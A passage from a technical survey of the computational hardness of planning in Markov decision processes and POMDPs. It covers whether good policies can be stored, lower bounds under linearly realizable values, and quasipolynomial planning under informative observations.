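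The formula gives the worst case. If every value at the bottom is too high by the same amount, the planner still makes the same choice. Errors matter when they differ between states, and overestimates are especially troublesome because the planner picks the highest value.

A short search can also correct an outdated stored value. Suppose the unlocked exit has opened in cell 3 of the corridor, and a robot in cell 2 looks one step ahead with an up-to-date simulator. It estimates 0.66 for going right and 0.32 for going left, so it heads for the exit instead of the key. If the new exit were five cells away in a longer corridor, a one-step search would not reach it, and the robot would still go for the key.

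## Whether a good policy can be worked out in advance and stored

A planner that searches from each new state, as in sparse sampling, repeats a large computation at every step. It could instead compute a policy once, before the run begins, and store it. For example, a manufacturer might use a supercomputer for a year to compute a delivery robot's policy, then load that policy onto a small chip. This solves the problem only if a good policy is small enough to fit on the chip.

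A good policy is often small enough to store. The corridor robot needs one action for each of eight states. An MDP given as a table with 1,000 states and a horizon of 100 needs at most 100,000 stored actions, one for each state at each step. An agent that observes nothing needs only a list of H actions. Finding the best list is NP-complete, but it could be found in advance with unlimited computing time.

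The hardness results so far don't show whether a good policy can be stored, because a solution can be hard to find and still be short. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (Liberatore, 2004) gives the halting problem as an extreme case, since it is undecidable but the answer for any particular program is a single bit. Showing that good policies can't be stored requires a different kind of argument.

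### Guess a policy, then check it

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* gave such an argument for POMDPs specified as tables. It proved that, unless PSPACE equals the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, some POMDPs have no optimal policy that an agent can store and run, however much preparation is allowed. Here, storing a policy means keeping a description whose length is polynomial in the size of the table, and running it means using a fixed program to compute the next action from the description and the history in polynomial time. Without the limit on running time, the table itself would count as a description, since it determines an optimal policy.

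The polynomial hierarchy sorts problems by how often they switch between "there is" and "for all". NP problems need only one "there is". A problem at the second level is to decide whether there is a short string x such that, for every short string y, the pair passes a quick check. Each further level adds another switch. PSPACE contains every level because it includes the problem of deciding whether a quantified formula is true, and the number of switches in such a formula can grow with its length.

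The proof is easiest to follow in the game with the hidden clause, where the agent can be certain of its reward exactly when the formula is true.

If every POMDP had an optimal policy with a short description, one could decide whether a formula is true by asking whether some policy with a short description gets the reward for every sequence of coin tosses and every hidden clause. With 60 variables, half of them set by coins, there are about a billion toss sequences, but checking any one of them only requires running the policy through a single game.

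The description of an optimal policy passes every check if the formula is true, and no description does if it is false. Whether the formula is true is now a question of the form "there is a short x such that, for every short y", which places it at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Every problem in PSPACE reduces to the formula game, so PSPACE would equal the second level. Any number of switches between "there is" and "for every" could then be reduced to one. Theorists consider this very unlikely, but nobody has ruled it out.

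Some formulas still have short policies. In the earlier example with two clauses, the agent wins by setting y to the opposite of x. Thirty separate copies of that formula, played one after another, also allow about a billion toss sequences, and the same rule wins on all of them. But if the two classes differ, some true formulas have no rule that is both short and quick to follow.

The theorem needs some unproved assumption, because an unconditional proof that some policies can't be stored would also prove that P differs from PSPACE. An agent could store the POMDP's table and compute each action with the slow recursion that needs only polynomial memory. If P = PSPACE, a faster program could compute the same actions in polynomial time, so every POMDP would have an optimal policy that an agent could store and run. Liberatore proved the corresponding result for fully observed worlds with compact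 descriptions.

### Allowing some error and more space

An agent may not need an exactly optimal policy, and its memory may be large. Golowich and colleagues extended the theorem to cover both possibilities. They consider POMDPs of size n in which each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. The policy may fall short of the optimal total reward by any fixed amount ε, and its description may be as long as

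$$2^{(\log n)^c}$$

for any constant c. With n = 1,000, c = 2 and logarithms to base 2, that is about 10³⁰ symbols, more than any computer could hold, though far below the 10³⁰¹ or so that 2ⁿ would allow. If descriptions of this length were enough for every POMDP, the exponential hierarchy would collapse to its second level. This hierarchy resembles the polynomial one, except that the strings and the checks can be exponentially long. A collapse would mean that the higher levels contain nothing new, which is also considered unlikely.

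The proof needs a different check because a near-optimal policy may lose on a few toss sequences, so it could fail a test that requires it to win every time. Golowich and colleagues start from the construction by Lusena and colleagues, in which the optimal reward is clearly higher for a "yes" than for a "no", and simulate the guessed policy to estimate its average reward.

Suppose ε is 1, total rewards lie between 0 and 100, and the answer is "yes" if the optimal value is at least 90 and "no" if it is below 87. Some storable policy then earns at least 89 on average in a "yes" case, while every policy earns less than 87 on average in a "no" case. The checker simulates the guessed policy and accepts if its average total reward is at least 88. About 5,500 runs are enough to keep the chance of a wrong verdict to at most one in three.

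Every problem in PSPACE, including showing that a logical formula has no satisfying assignment, would then have proofs of quasipolynomial length that a randomised checker could verify. An earlier theorem shows that such proofs of unsatisfiability would collapse the exponential hierarchy.

Neither theorem assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so both still hold now that it has been refuted. Aaronson says in *Podcast about the Topic* that the new algorithm for 3-SAT takes roughly exp(n/√log n) time, which is only slightly less than exponential.

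### Short rules and nothing hidden

A fully observed world with 60 yes-or-no facts has too many states for a table that lists an action for each one. But its rules may fit on a few pages, and so might a good policy if it is written as a formula, a decision tree or a neural network. Theorists cover all these forms at once by studying circuits, networks of AND, OR and NOT gates, because a circuit of polynomial size can reproduce the output of any program that runs in polynomial time.

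Liberatore describes a world that works like a betting game. Random draws first generate a logical formula with n variables. The agent bets on whether any assignment satisfies the formula, and coin tosses then pick an assignment. A bet on "unsatisfiable" always pays 2. A bet on "satisfiable" pays 2^(n+1) if the chosen assignment satisfies the formula, and 1 otherwise.

With ten variables, there are 1,024 assignments and the large prize is 2,048. Betting on "satisfiable" is worth (1,023 + 2,048)/1,024, or about 3, if exactly one assignment satisfies the formula, and 1 if none does. An optimal policy therefore bets correctly on every formula that the draws might produce. A small circuit for that policy would decide the satisfiability of every formula with n variables.

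There is only one such world for each n, so designers could spend as long as they liked looking for its circuit. The class P/poly captures this kind of preparation because it contains the problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve, with one circuit for each input length, however hard those circuits are to find. Liberatore proved that if every compactly described MDP had an optimal policy of polynomial size, P/poly would contain NP. The polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to its second level.

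However, an agent can do very well in this game without an optimal policy. It would lose practically nothing by always betting on "unsatisfiable", because with ten variables the draws produce 8,000 clauses, and the chance that any assignment satisfies them all is less than 1 in 10⁴⁶⁰.

*A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* (Allender, Arora and colleagues, 2002) proves a result that also applies to poor approximations. The proof uses Shamir's theorem, which gives every problem in PSPACE an interactive proof between a prover and a checker. The right replies always convince the checker if the answer is "yes", but if it is "no", the checker almost certainly rejects, whatever the prover replies.

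In this MDP, the agent plays the prover, and the state is a complete record of the checker's memory. At some steps, the agent sends the checker a 0 or a 1. At other steps, a coin flip supplies a random bit for the checker's next question, or the checker carries out one step of its computation. The agent sees all of this. It gets a reward if the checker accepts, so its expected reward is proportional to the probability that the checker accepts.

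The transition rules are short because each bit of the next state depends on only a few bits of the current one. The reward depends on a single bit that records whether the checker has accepted. The family contains one MDP for each input length n, and the starting state holds the question the checker must decide.

If a small circuit could play the prover's part well, connecting it to the checker would give a small machine that answers the original question without a prover of unlimited power. Even a poor imitation of the prover would be enough. If the circuit makes the checker accept only once in 1,000 attempts when the answer is "yes", it has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 3,000 attempts. When the answer is "no", each attempt has an exponentially small chance of success, so all 3,000 will almost certainly fail.

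A family of small circuits that played this well would therefore put all of PSPACE into P/poly. Allender and colleagues assume that PSPACE is not contained in P/poly, which is a weaker assumption than Liberatore's result needs, because PSPACE contains NP. Under this assumption, for any polynomial limit on circuit size and any polynomial factor, there are infinitely many n for which no circuit within the limit comes within that factor of the optimal reward. A factor of n³, for example, is a billion when n = 1,000. The theorem does not identify the values of n at which storage fails. A slightly stronger assumption rules out even approximations within an exponential factor.

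Allender and colleagues note that one can choose the underlying problem so that every small circuit performs badly on a substantial fraction of starting states.

### What a small store of values has to lose

The same limit applies to stored values. Each bit the agent sends in this MDP leads to a single known state, so an agent with stored values could look up the values of both possible next states and send the bit that leads to the better one. If every stored value were within d of the correct one, each choice would lose at most 2d in value, and T choices would lose at most 2dT.

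Suppose the agent makes T = 1,000 choices and a perfect prover would be certain of a reward of 1. If the agent's stored values were accurate to within 1/(4T), or 1/4,000, it would get at least half the reward. For infinitely many n, no store of polynomial size can achieve this. Some of its values must be wrong by more than 1/(4T), and those errors must change the agent's choices enough to make it lose most of the reward. A larger store or further search before each choice could still help, but in the worst case both become impractical as n grows.

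Values can also be harder to represent than the policy. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) describes a world whose state contains a circuit with n gates. At each step the agent picks a gate, and if that gate's inputs are known, its output appears. The agent gets a reward if the final gate's output is 1.

The best policy is to work through the gates in order. The agent can't influence the result, so the value of the starting state is 1 if the circuit outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. To know that value in advance, the agent would have to evaluate the whole circuit at once. Circuit evaluation is P-complete, so a neural network with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width probably can't do it.

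*On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves, without unproved assumptions, that some simple worlds have optimal values that no circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size can compute. This obstacle is much weaker than the one Allender and colleagues found, because a deeper circuit could compute the values, and so could a short program that evaluates the gates one at a time. The result also covers only circuits made of AND, OR and NOT gates, and Feng and Zhong point out that a neural network with a fixed number of layers can represent the same values.

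Liberatore found a similar gap between the description lengths of policies and their value functions. Suppose an agent sets the variables of a formula by tossing coins and gets a reward of 1 if the result satisfies the formula. The policy is to toss the next coin, but its exact value is the fraction of all assignments that satisfy the formula. Some policies with short descriptions have exact value functions with no short description, unless two complexity classes that theorists believe to be different are equal. If each action has only a few possible outcomes, a short description of the value function also provides a short description of the policy, because an agent can recover the policy from the values by looking one step ahead.

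A designer who insists on a short, exact value function may therefore miss a better policy that would fit in the same memory. Searching for such a value function is easier, though, because deciding whether a sufficiently good one of a given size exists belongs to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, while the same question about policies is complete for the harder class NP^PP. Liberatore left the case of approximate values open. In the coin-tossing example they are easy to obtain, since 1,000 simulated runs usually estimate the fraction to within about three percentage points.

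### Worlds built to be hard

All these worlds are designed to encode difficult computations. Feng and Zhong describe another in which the agent can either try to satisfy a logical formula or give up at the start for half the reward. They compare the formula to the road conditions and weather facing a self-driving car, which the car can't change. The comparison shows that the two problems have the same parts, but it gives no reason to expect roads and weather to be as intricate as an arbitrary formula. Golowich and colleagues describe the results about hidden states as worst-case, and they prove that near-optimal policies have much shorter descriptions when observations are informative enough.

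Many large worlds have values that are easy to store. Liberatore mentions a world of ten coins in which each action tosses one coin. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 if every coin shows heads at the end, and it may leave the coins alone once they do. The best policy is to toss any coin that shows tails. With k tails and t tosses left, the value is the probability of getting at least k heads in t fair tosses, which is 1/2 for two tails and three tosses.

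The value depends only on the number of tails. Sixty coins have about 10¹⁸ possible arrangements, but the agent needs only 61 values for each number of tosses left, or 6,100 for a horizon of 100. If each coin had its own probability of landing heads, the value would also depend on which coins show tails. A short program could still compute it from the list of those coins by working out how likely they are to need more than t tosses in total.

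A small change to the reward makes the values hard to store. Suppose cards beside the coins show a logical formula with 60 variables, and the agent earns a reward only if the final pattern of heads and tails, read as true and false, satisfies the formula. The cards are part of the state and can show any formula up to a certain length. With 600 tosses, an agent that knew a satisfying pattern would almost certainly reach it. The value at the start is therefore almost 1 if the formula is satisfiable and exactly 0 if it isn't.

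Stored values with errors of up to 0.4 would still be enough to tell these cases apart. As the number of coins grows, a store of polynomial size can't stay that accurate for every formula unless P/poly contains NP. If the cards always showed the same formula, the designer could work out one satisfying pattern in advance and store it in 60 bits.

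## Knowing that values have a short formula does not reveal it

Suppose the values in some world do have a short description, and the planner knows what form it takes. A delivery robot might judge each action by the distance to the next address, the charge left in its battery and a few dozen other measurable features. The value of an action is then a weighted sum of d features:

$$Q(s,a) = w_1 f_1(s,a) + w_2 f_2(s,a) + \cdots + w_d f_d(s,a)$$

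Here Q(s,a) is the expected total reward for taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The planner can compute the features f₁ to f_d but isn't given the weights w₁ to w_d, which are the same in every state.

Given the exact values of d sufficiently different actions, the planner could solve d equations for the weights. But a simulator returns only a reward and a next state. An action's value also depends on later rewards under an optimal policy, which the planner hasn't found yet.

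In *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári proved that finding a good action can still take an enormous number of queries. In the worst case, the number is at least the smaller of

$$e^{\Omega(d)} \quad\text{and}\quad \Omega(2^H)$$

where Ω means "at least some fixed multiple of". Like the bound for the tree with one rewarding leaf, this one does not depend on P ≠ NP. Sparse sampling, which ignores the features, also needs exponentially many queries as the horizon grows.

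### One good action among 10¹⁷

The proof uses a world with a huge number of actions, one of which is secretly the best in every state. Each action a has a vector v_a of length 1. The product ⟨v_a, v_b⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. It is 1 when a and b are the same action and between −0.2 and 0.2 otherwise, so the vectors of different actions are almost at right angles.

In d dimensions, at most d vectors can all be exactly at right angles to each other, but the number grows exponentially with d if small deviations are allowed. Vectors with 8,000 entries have room for about 2 × 10¹⁷ actions, roughly the number of ways to set 58 on-off switches.

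For a horizon of 60 steps, the values at the start are

$$Q(a) = 0.2 + \tfrac{1}{3}\,\langle v_a, v_{a^*}\rangle$$

where a* is the secret action. It is worth 0.53, and every other action is worth between 0.13 and 0.27. The formula uses 8,001 features, which are a constant and the 8,000 entries of v_a. Apart from a scaling factor, the weights on those entries are the secret action's own vector, so finding the weights amounts to finding the action.

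Taking the secret action immediately gives a reward equal to its full value and ends the run. Any other untried action gives no reward and leads to a new state, where the secret action is still best but is typically worth about half as much. Repeating an earlier action ends the run with no reward. If the agent reaches the last step and takes another wrong action, it gets a reward of 1 with probability below 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ and 0 otherwise.

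The features in later states must satisfy the Bellman equation without revealing the secret action. The equation requires the value of a wrong action to equal the value of the secret action in the state that follows. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári therefore scale the features of every action in the new state as if that action were the secret one. Because this scaling treats all actions alike, the features don't reveal which one is best.

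The planner can therefore only try actions until it hits the secret one, or study the last-step rewards, which are almost always 0 and whose probabilities depend slightly on the secret vector. For this example, the proof implies that a planner guaranteed to lose at most 0.07 needs about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ queries, which would take more than 500 years at a million queries a second.

### Fitting the weights backwards

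Least-squares value iteration is the natural way to use the features. It is a form of backward induction that stores a fitted formula instead of a table. At the last step, an action's value is its expected reward. The planner picks a small set of informative states and actions, samples each many times, and chooses the weights that minimise the squared errors. For the step before, it adds each sampled reward to the fitted value of the best next action, fits new weights to the totals, and continues back to the start.

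Each fit can magnify the errors of the fit before it. In the analysis by Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, the bound on the error grows by a factor of about 2 + √(2d) per step. With ten features the factor is 6.5, so over ten steps an error could grow more than 100 million times. To keep the final loss below δ, the planner takes enough samples to make the initial errors tiny, which requires on the order of

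$$\frac{H^5 (2d)^{H+1}}{\delta^2}$$

queries, ignoring logarithms. For ten features, ten steps and a permitted loss of 1 out of a possible 10, that is about 2 × 10¹⁹. The count does not depend on the number of states or actions, but it is still exponential in the horizon.

### Smaller sets of actions

The 2020 proof requires about 10¹⁷ actions, and few agents have that many to choose from. *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (Weisz, Szepesvári and György, 2021) showed that the problem can remain exponentially hard even when the number of actions is only about the smaller of d^(1/4) and H^(1/2).

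In this world, the secret is a list of p plus and minus signs, and the agent enters guesses over many steps. A guess close enough to the secret ends the search with a reward. After a bad guess, the agent has to make a substantially different one, and the reward still available shrinks. With p = 30, there are about a billion possible secrets, and the problem requires 900 steps and 810,000 features, ignoring constants. It needs so many features because the value is a fourth-degree polynomial in the signs, and writing it as a weighted sum requires a separate feature for each product of up to four signs.

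Weisz and colleagues found that a polynomial number of queries is often enough if the number of actions A is fixed. Their planner, TensorPlan, uses a number of queries polynomial in (dH/δ)^A. When dH/δ is 100, (dH/δ)^A is 10,000 for two actions and 10²⁰ for ten. The result applies when the optimal values of states are linear in the features. If the optimal values of actions are linear instead, the result also requires deterministic moves, and they left the case of random moves open.

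### When the weights are easy to find

The difficulty disappears in a fully deterministic world. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Deterministic Systems with Value Function Generalization* (Wen and Van Roy, 2013) describes an agent that tracks all the weights consistent with its experience and acts on the most optimistic of them. If the prediction comes true, the agent has acted optimally, and if not, its experience supplies a new equation that rules the prediction out. With d weights to determine, the prediction can fail in at most d runs.

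The secret-action world is deterministic except for its last-step rewards. If those rewards were fixed instead of rare prizes, the planner could read them exactly, however small they were, and solve for the weights. A little noise doesn't always ruin the method. When Wen and Van Roy added small random disturbances to a simulated pendulum, their agent still did far better than least-squares value iteration.

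Planning is also efficient when the features fit the values of every policy, not just the optimal one. The planner can start with any policy, run it repeatedly in the simulator, and average the total rewards. This measures the policy's values directly, so the planner can fit the weights without relying on an earlier fit. It then switches to the actions with the highest fitted values and measures the new policy the same way. This method fails if only the optimal values are linear, because the planner would have to run the optimal policy to measure them.

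Approximate features are enough if the planner accepts a larger loss. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári report that if d features fit every policy's values to within an error e, a planner can achieve a loss of about √d × e with a polynomial number of queries. With 100 features and an error of 0.01, the loss is about 0.1. Reducing it to about 0.01 can again take exponentially many queries.

A third condition that helps is a clear gap in value between the best and second-best actions in every state. With a simulator, the planner can then identify the best last-step actions with certainty, run them to measure the values one step earlier, and work backwards without accumulating errors. The secret-action world has no such gap near the end of the run, where all the values are tiny.

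### Enough information, but too much computation

Even when a modest number of samples contains enough information to find a good policy, computing that policy can take too long. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*, studied worlds where the optimal values of both states and actions are linear in known features. Earlier work had shown that a polynomial number of samples is enough to find a good policy in these worlds. They proved that, unless NP = RP, no randomised algorithm can find one in polynomial time, even with two actions and deterministic transitions.

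The reduction starts from a 3-SAT formula with at most one satisfying assignment. Each state of the MDP is an assignment. At each step the agent sees a false clause and flips one of its three variables. The clause is true in the solution, so at least one of the three variables must be set wrongly, and flipping it brings the agent closer to the solution. Reaching the solution earns a large reward. Running out of time earns a reward so rarely that a fast planner will almost certainly see only zeros, so it can't find a good policy without finding the solution.

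If true is written as 1 and false as −1, the number of wrong variables is a constant plus a weighted sum of the current settings, with weights determined by the solution. For example, if the solution is (1, −1, 1) and the current assignment is (1, 1, 1), the products of matching entries add up to 1, so the number of wrong variables is (3 − 1)/2 = 1. The optimal value is a polynomial in the number of wrong variables, so it is linear in products of the settings. A planner can compute these products easily, but their correct weights encode the solution.

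In *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023) strengthened the bound to exponential time. Their result assumes the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which even algorithms that make random choices need exponential time to solve 3-SAT. They also note that time proportional to dH is enough if the rewards are deterministic as well.

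Another simplifying assumption is that the features fit the values of a chosen set of policies. In *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability*, Karimi and Tan (2025) showed that matching the best policy in the set is still NP-hard when the policies pick the action with the highest weighted score. For policies that choose randomly but favour high scores, they proved an exponential lower bound on running time under the randomised exponential time hypothesis.

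| Source | Lower bound on computation | Assumption | Does the assumption stand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kane and colleagues, 2022 | More than polynomial | NP ≠ RP | Unproved, widely believed |
| Kane and colleagues, 2022 | Quasipolynomial | Randomised ETH | Refuted |
| Kane and colleagues, 2023 | Exponential | Randomised ETH | Refuted |
| Karimi and Tan, highest-score policies | More than polynomial | P ≠ NP | Unproved, widely believed |
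| Karimi and Tan, random policies | Exponential | Randomised ETH | Refuted |

Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the randomised hypothesis as well as the original one, because its algorithm is deterministic and a randomised algorithm doesn't have to use randomness. The three bounds that relied on the randomised hypothesis have lost that support but may still be true. A planner that beat the quasipolynomial bound would solve 3-SAT formulas with at most one solution in about 2^(n/log n) time, where n is the number of variables. That is faster than the running time Computational Complexity gives for OpenAI's algorithm. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

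### Where the weights can come from

Once an agent has the weights, it needs little computation to use them. With 8,001 features and ten possible actions, it can compare the actions in any state with about 80,000 multiplications and no simulator. Wen and Van Roy point out that an agent with a fitted value function can make decisions without solving a planning problem that may be intractable. An agent may therefore be able to store and use a value function that it could never derive when it has to act. In that case, the weights have to come from earlier learning, from evolution or from a designer.

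The lower bound also applies to learning done in advance, because making the queries earlier doesn't reduce the number needed to find a good action. But a learner can make many more queries than an agent that must act now. In the example with 2 × 10¹⁷ actions, ten thousand simulators, each answering a million queries a second, could try every action in about nine months. The agent could then store the best one in 58 bits. With 10,000 features instead of 8,000, and a slightly longer horizon, the same search would take about 16,000 years.

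Learning without a simulator is at least as hard, because the agent can't return to a chosen state and try again. Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, showed that a clear gap between the best two actions no longer helps in this setting. In the problem they construct, every action has at least an even chance of ending the run, so an agent has at most about one chance in a billion of surviving 30 steps. A planner with a simulator could query the late states directly, but this agent almost never sees them. As in the 2020 proof, the problem has exponentially many actions.

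Features that fit every policy help here too, though the known guarantees are weaker. When a learner improves its policy, its old measurements no longer describe the new one, and without a simulator it may never return to the same states. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (Ke, Zhang and Wang, 2026) avoids this by fixing the policy in states where the learner already has enough data, so the old measurements remain valid. It is the first method for this setting with a proven polynomial running time, but it requires deterministic moves. After T runs, its average loss is on the order of dH³/√T, ignoring logarithms. With ten features and ten steps, reducing the average loss to 1 out of a possible 10 takes about 100 million runs.

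The same limit applies to evolution if its only information about the weights comes from how organisms fare in that world. A large population can make many trials in parallel, and its descendants can inherit the result, but the total number of trials still has to reach the bound. But both evolution and a learner can start with experience from related worlds. If that experience had narrowed the secret action to a thousand candidates, a thousand queries would be enough to find it.

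The query bound does not apply to a designer who can read the simulator's program. The designer can find the secret action there, just as the planner can look up the hidden leaf's address, and give the agent the weights without running any simulations.

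## Planning when observations are informative

The proofs that hidden states make planning hard rely on agents that learn very little from their observations. In the game with the hidden clause, no observation depends on the randomly chosen clause. Golowich and colleagues found that if every observation carries some information about the state, near-optimal planning takes quasipolynomial time, of the form n to a power of log n, instead of exponential time.

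### A sensor that is right half the time

Suppose a robot moves among ten rooms and gets one sensor reading per step. Half the time the reading is the robot's actual room, and otherwise it is one of the ten rooms chosen at random. The robot can't tell which kind of reading it got. Before this work, nobody knew how hard near-optimal planning was, even with this simple sensor.

The general condition, observability, compares the readings that two different beliefs predict. Let P_b(y) be the probability of observation y when the state is drawn from belief b. The observations are γ-observable if, for any two beliefs b and b′,

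$$\sum_y |P_b(y) - P_{b'}(y)| \;\ge\; \gamma \sum_s |b(s) - b'(s)|$$

Suppose one belief puts the robot in room 4 for certain, and another splits the probability evenly between rooms 4 and 7. The beliefs differ by 0.5 on each of the two rooms, or 1 in total. Under the first belief, the reading "4" has probability 0.55 and "7" has probability 0.05. Under the second, each has probability 0.3. These reading probabilities differ by 0.5 in total, half the difference between the beliefs. The same ratio holds for every pair of beliefs, so γ is 1/2. For an agent that sees nothing, γ is 0.

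The condition does not restrict how the state changes over time. Golowich and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a designer can often add or improve sensors but may be unable to change the dynamics. However, the condition requires at least as many possible observations as states.

A weaker condition, that any two *states* produce clearly different observations, is not enough. Suppose there are four symbols and three clauses, each with two versions. Clause 1 shows a random symbol from {1, 3} in one version and from {2, 4} in the other. Clause 2 uses {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and clause 3 uses {1, 4} and {2, 3}. Each version of a clause is a state, and no two of the six states share more than half of their observations. But if a fresh coin toss picks the version at each step, all four symbols are equally likely whichever clause is present, so the agent learns nothing about the clause.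 Golowich and colleagues used a larger construction of this kind to encode logical formulas. Unless P = NP, no planner can handle all such sensors in time polynomial in the size of the problem and in 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error.

### Beliefs forget where they started

Two observers follow the same robot and see the same readings, but only one knows which room it started in. If the readings are informative, their beliefs about where it is soon become similar.

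Some readings move two observers' beliefs further apart. Suppose there are two rooms and a sensor that is right 75% of the time. An accurate observer gives room 1 a probability of 99%, and a less informed one gives it 90%. If the next reading is "room 2", these probabilities fall to 97% and 75%, so the gap widens from 9 percentage points to 22. If it is "room 1", they rise to 99.7% and 96.4%, and the gap shrinks to about 3 points. The reading "room 1" has a probability of about 75%, so on average the gap falls to about 8 points. When the robot moves, both observers update their beliefs by the same rule, which can't push the beliefs further apart.

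Earlier work had shown that such gaps shrink, but only polynomially. That is too slow for planning, because the planner needs very accurate beliefs and would have to look back further than the start of the run. Golowich and colleagues proved that the average gap shrinks exponentially. If one observer starts with a uniform belief over S states, the average total difference after t steps is at most

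$$4S\left(1 - \frac{\gamma^4}{2^{40}}\right)^{t}$$

The proof considers two cases for each observation. If the disagreement between the two beliefs after the observation varies a lot with what is observed, the average of its square root falls. For example, 0 and 4 average 2, whose square root is 1.41, but their square roots average only 1. If the disagreement varies little, the two beliefs must predict noticeably different observations, and seeing the observation then reduces the disagreement directly.

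A poor sensor makes forgetting slow. With two states and a sensor that is right with probability 1/2 + γ, the time needed grows in proportion to 1/γ², so reducing γ by a factor of ten makes forgetting take about a hundred times as long.

### Planning from a short window

Because old information matters less and less, the agent can act on only a window of its last L actions and observations. For each possible window, the planner starts with a uniform belief over states and updates it using the window's actions and observations. It then runs backward induction, storing one value for each window and step instead of one for each full history.

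If these approximate beliefs are off by at most δ on average, the resulting policy loses at most 2H²δ, where H is the horizon and rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. The errors shrink exponentially with L, so L only has to grow logarithmically. The running time is on the order of

$$H\,(OA)^{\,C\log(SH/\varepsilon)/\gamma^4}$$

where O and A are the numbers of observations and actions, and C is a constant. If all the sizes are about K and both γ and ε are fixed, this is K to a multiple of log K. Doubling K from 1,000 to 2,000 multiplies K^(log₂ K) by two million. It would multiply K³ by 8 and 2^K by about 10³⁰¹.

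The planner's table, which stores the policy, also has only quasipolynomial size.

The constants are enormous, however. Suppose the robot in ten rooms has four actions, a horizon of 100 and a permitted total loss of 1. Its beliefs must be accurate to within 1/20,000 on average. At the proven rate of forgetting, that accuracy requires a window of about 240 trillion steps. A simpler argument by Golowich and colleagues, which scales worse with accuracy but better with γ, reduces the window to about 10 million steps. Both windows are far longer than the 100-step run, so for a problem of this size the theorem offers no improvement over listing every history.

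Forgetting can be much faster than the bound. If the robot never leaves its room, 39 readings are enough for the same accuracy, but there are still about 10⁶² possible 39-step windows. A computer can handle the roughly 100 million possible five-step windows, but the theorem does not guarantee that a policy based on them is good.

### Guessing the state from one observation

In November 2026, Dobson and colleagues found a weaker condition that also allows quasipolynomial planning. A POMDP is ρ-decodable if some rule, possibly randomized, guesses the state correctly from the current observation alone with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. With the half-right sensor, the robot can guess the state the sensor reports, so ρ is at least 1/2.

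Suppose instead that the robot sees only the colour of its room, and each colour appears in exactly two rooms. Two rooms of the same colour produce identical observations, so γ is 0. But the robot can guess between them correctly half the time, so ρ is 1/2. Decodability therefore covers cases that observability excludes, including some with fewer observations than states. Conversely, Dobson and colleagues proved that every γ-observable POMDP is at least γ²/9-decodable.

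The number of possible observations still limits how large ρ can be. For each observation, the guess probabilities add up to 1, so the success rates for all the states add up to at most the number of possible observations. With two possible readings and 1,000 rooms, ρ can't exceed 0.002.

Decodability can also be checked in polynomial time, because the guessing rule is a table of probabilities and a linear program can find the table with the highest worst-case success rate. Finding the best value of γ, by contrast, is NP-hard. Dobson and colleagues proved this by encoding the sparsest-cut problem, the problem of dividing a network into two parts with as few links between them as possible relative to their sizes.

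Their algorithm adds the guess to each observation. If the agent knew that its guess seven steps ago was right, it could discard everything earlier and compute its current belief from that guess and its actions and observations since. The agent doesn't know which guesses were right, but one can describe them as if a hidden coin came up heads with probability ρ/2 at each step and every guess made on heads was correct. The chance of no heads in L steps is (1 − ρ/2)^L, so a long enough window almost certainly contains a correct guess.

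The planner therefore keeps the last L actions, observations and guesses, along with a probability for each possible time of the most recent heads. It rounds these probabilities to a grid and runs backward induction over all the combinations. The window length is

$$L = \left\lceil \frac{2}{\rho}\ln\frac{4H^2}{\varepsilon} \right\rceil$$

unless the horizon is shorter. With ρ = 1/2 and ε = 1, that is 43 steps for a horizon of 100 and 61 for a horizon of 1,000. The running time, apart from a polynomial factor, is at most

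$$\left(\frac{C_1\,A\,O\,S\,H}{\varepsilon}\right)^{C_2\log(C_3H/\varepsilon)/\rho}$$

for some constants C₁, C₂ and C₃.

These windows are much shorter than those in the 2022 proof, but there are still far too many combinations to list. For the robot in ten rooms and a horizon of 100, the bound is about 10³⁷⁰ combinations per step, more than the 10¹⁶⁰ full histories. At 1,000 steps, the bound is about 10⁶⁵⁰ combinations, fewer than the 10¹⁶⁰⁰ full histories.

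This method does not need the agent to forget its starting belief. Dobson and colleagues describe a world like two buildings with 10,000 rooms each, in which a robot moves at random but never changes building. Half of its observations name one room in each building, and the robot is in one of the two. The rest hint at which building it is in, but they are right only 50.25% of the time. An observer who was not told the building at the start needs a very large number of hints to learn it, and the delay grows in proportion to the number of rooms. A planner that was told the building but kept only a short window of recent history would lose this information. The algorithm of Dobson and colleagues can retain it in the probabilities it carries forward. Guessing between the two named rooms is enough to make ρ at least 1/4.

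While running, both kinds of policy need only on the order of (log K)² bits of memory for fixed γ, ρ and ε. The agent also has to consult the planner's table, which is much larger. Dobson and colleagues leave open whether less memory would be enough.

Planning can also be efficient without informative observations. Hsu, Lee and Rong (2007), cited by Dobson and colleagues, assume that a small set of beliefs covers every belief the agent can reach, to within the required accuracy. This can hold even with a poor sensor, for example if the robot knows everything except which of two cells holds the key. Observability does not guarantee such a small cover. Golowich and colleagues give an example where covering every reachable belief takes exponentially many points, although a quasipolynomial number covers the beliefs well on average.

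### Exact planning with partial reveals

These algorithms find near-optimal policies, but Bovy and colleagues proved in October 2026 that exact planning stays PSPACE-hard even if every state has some chance of being revealed at every step.

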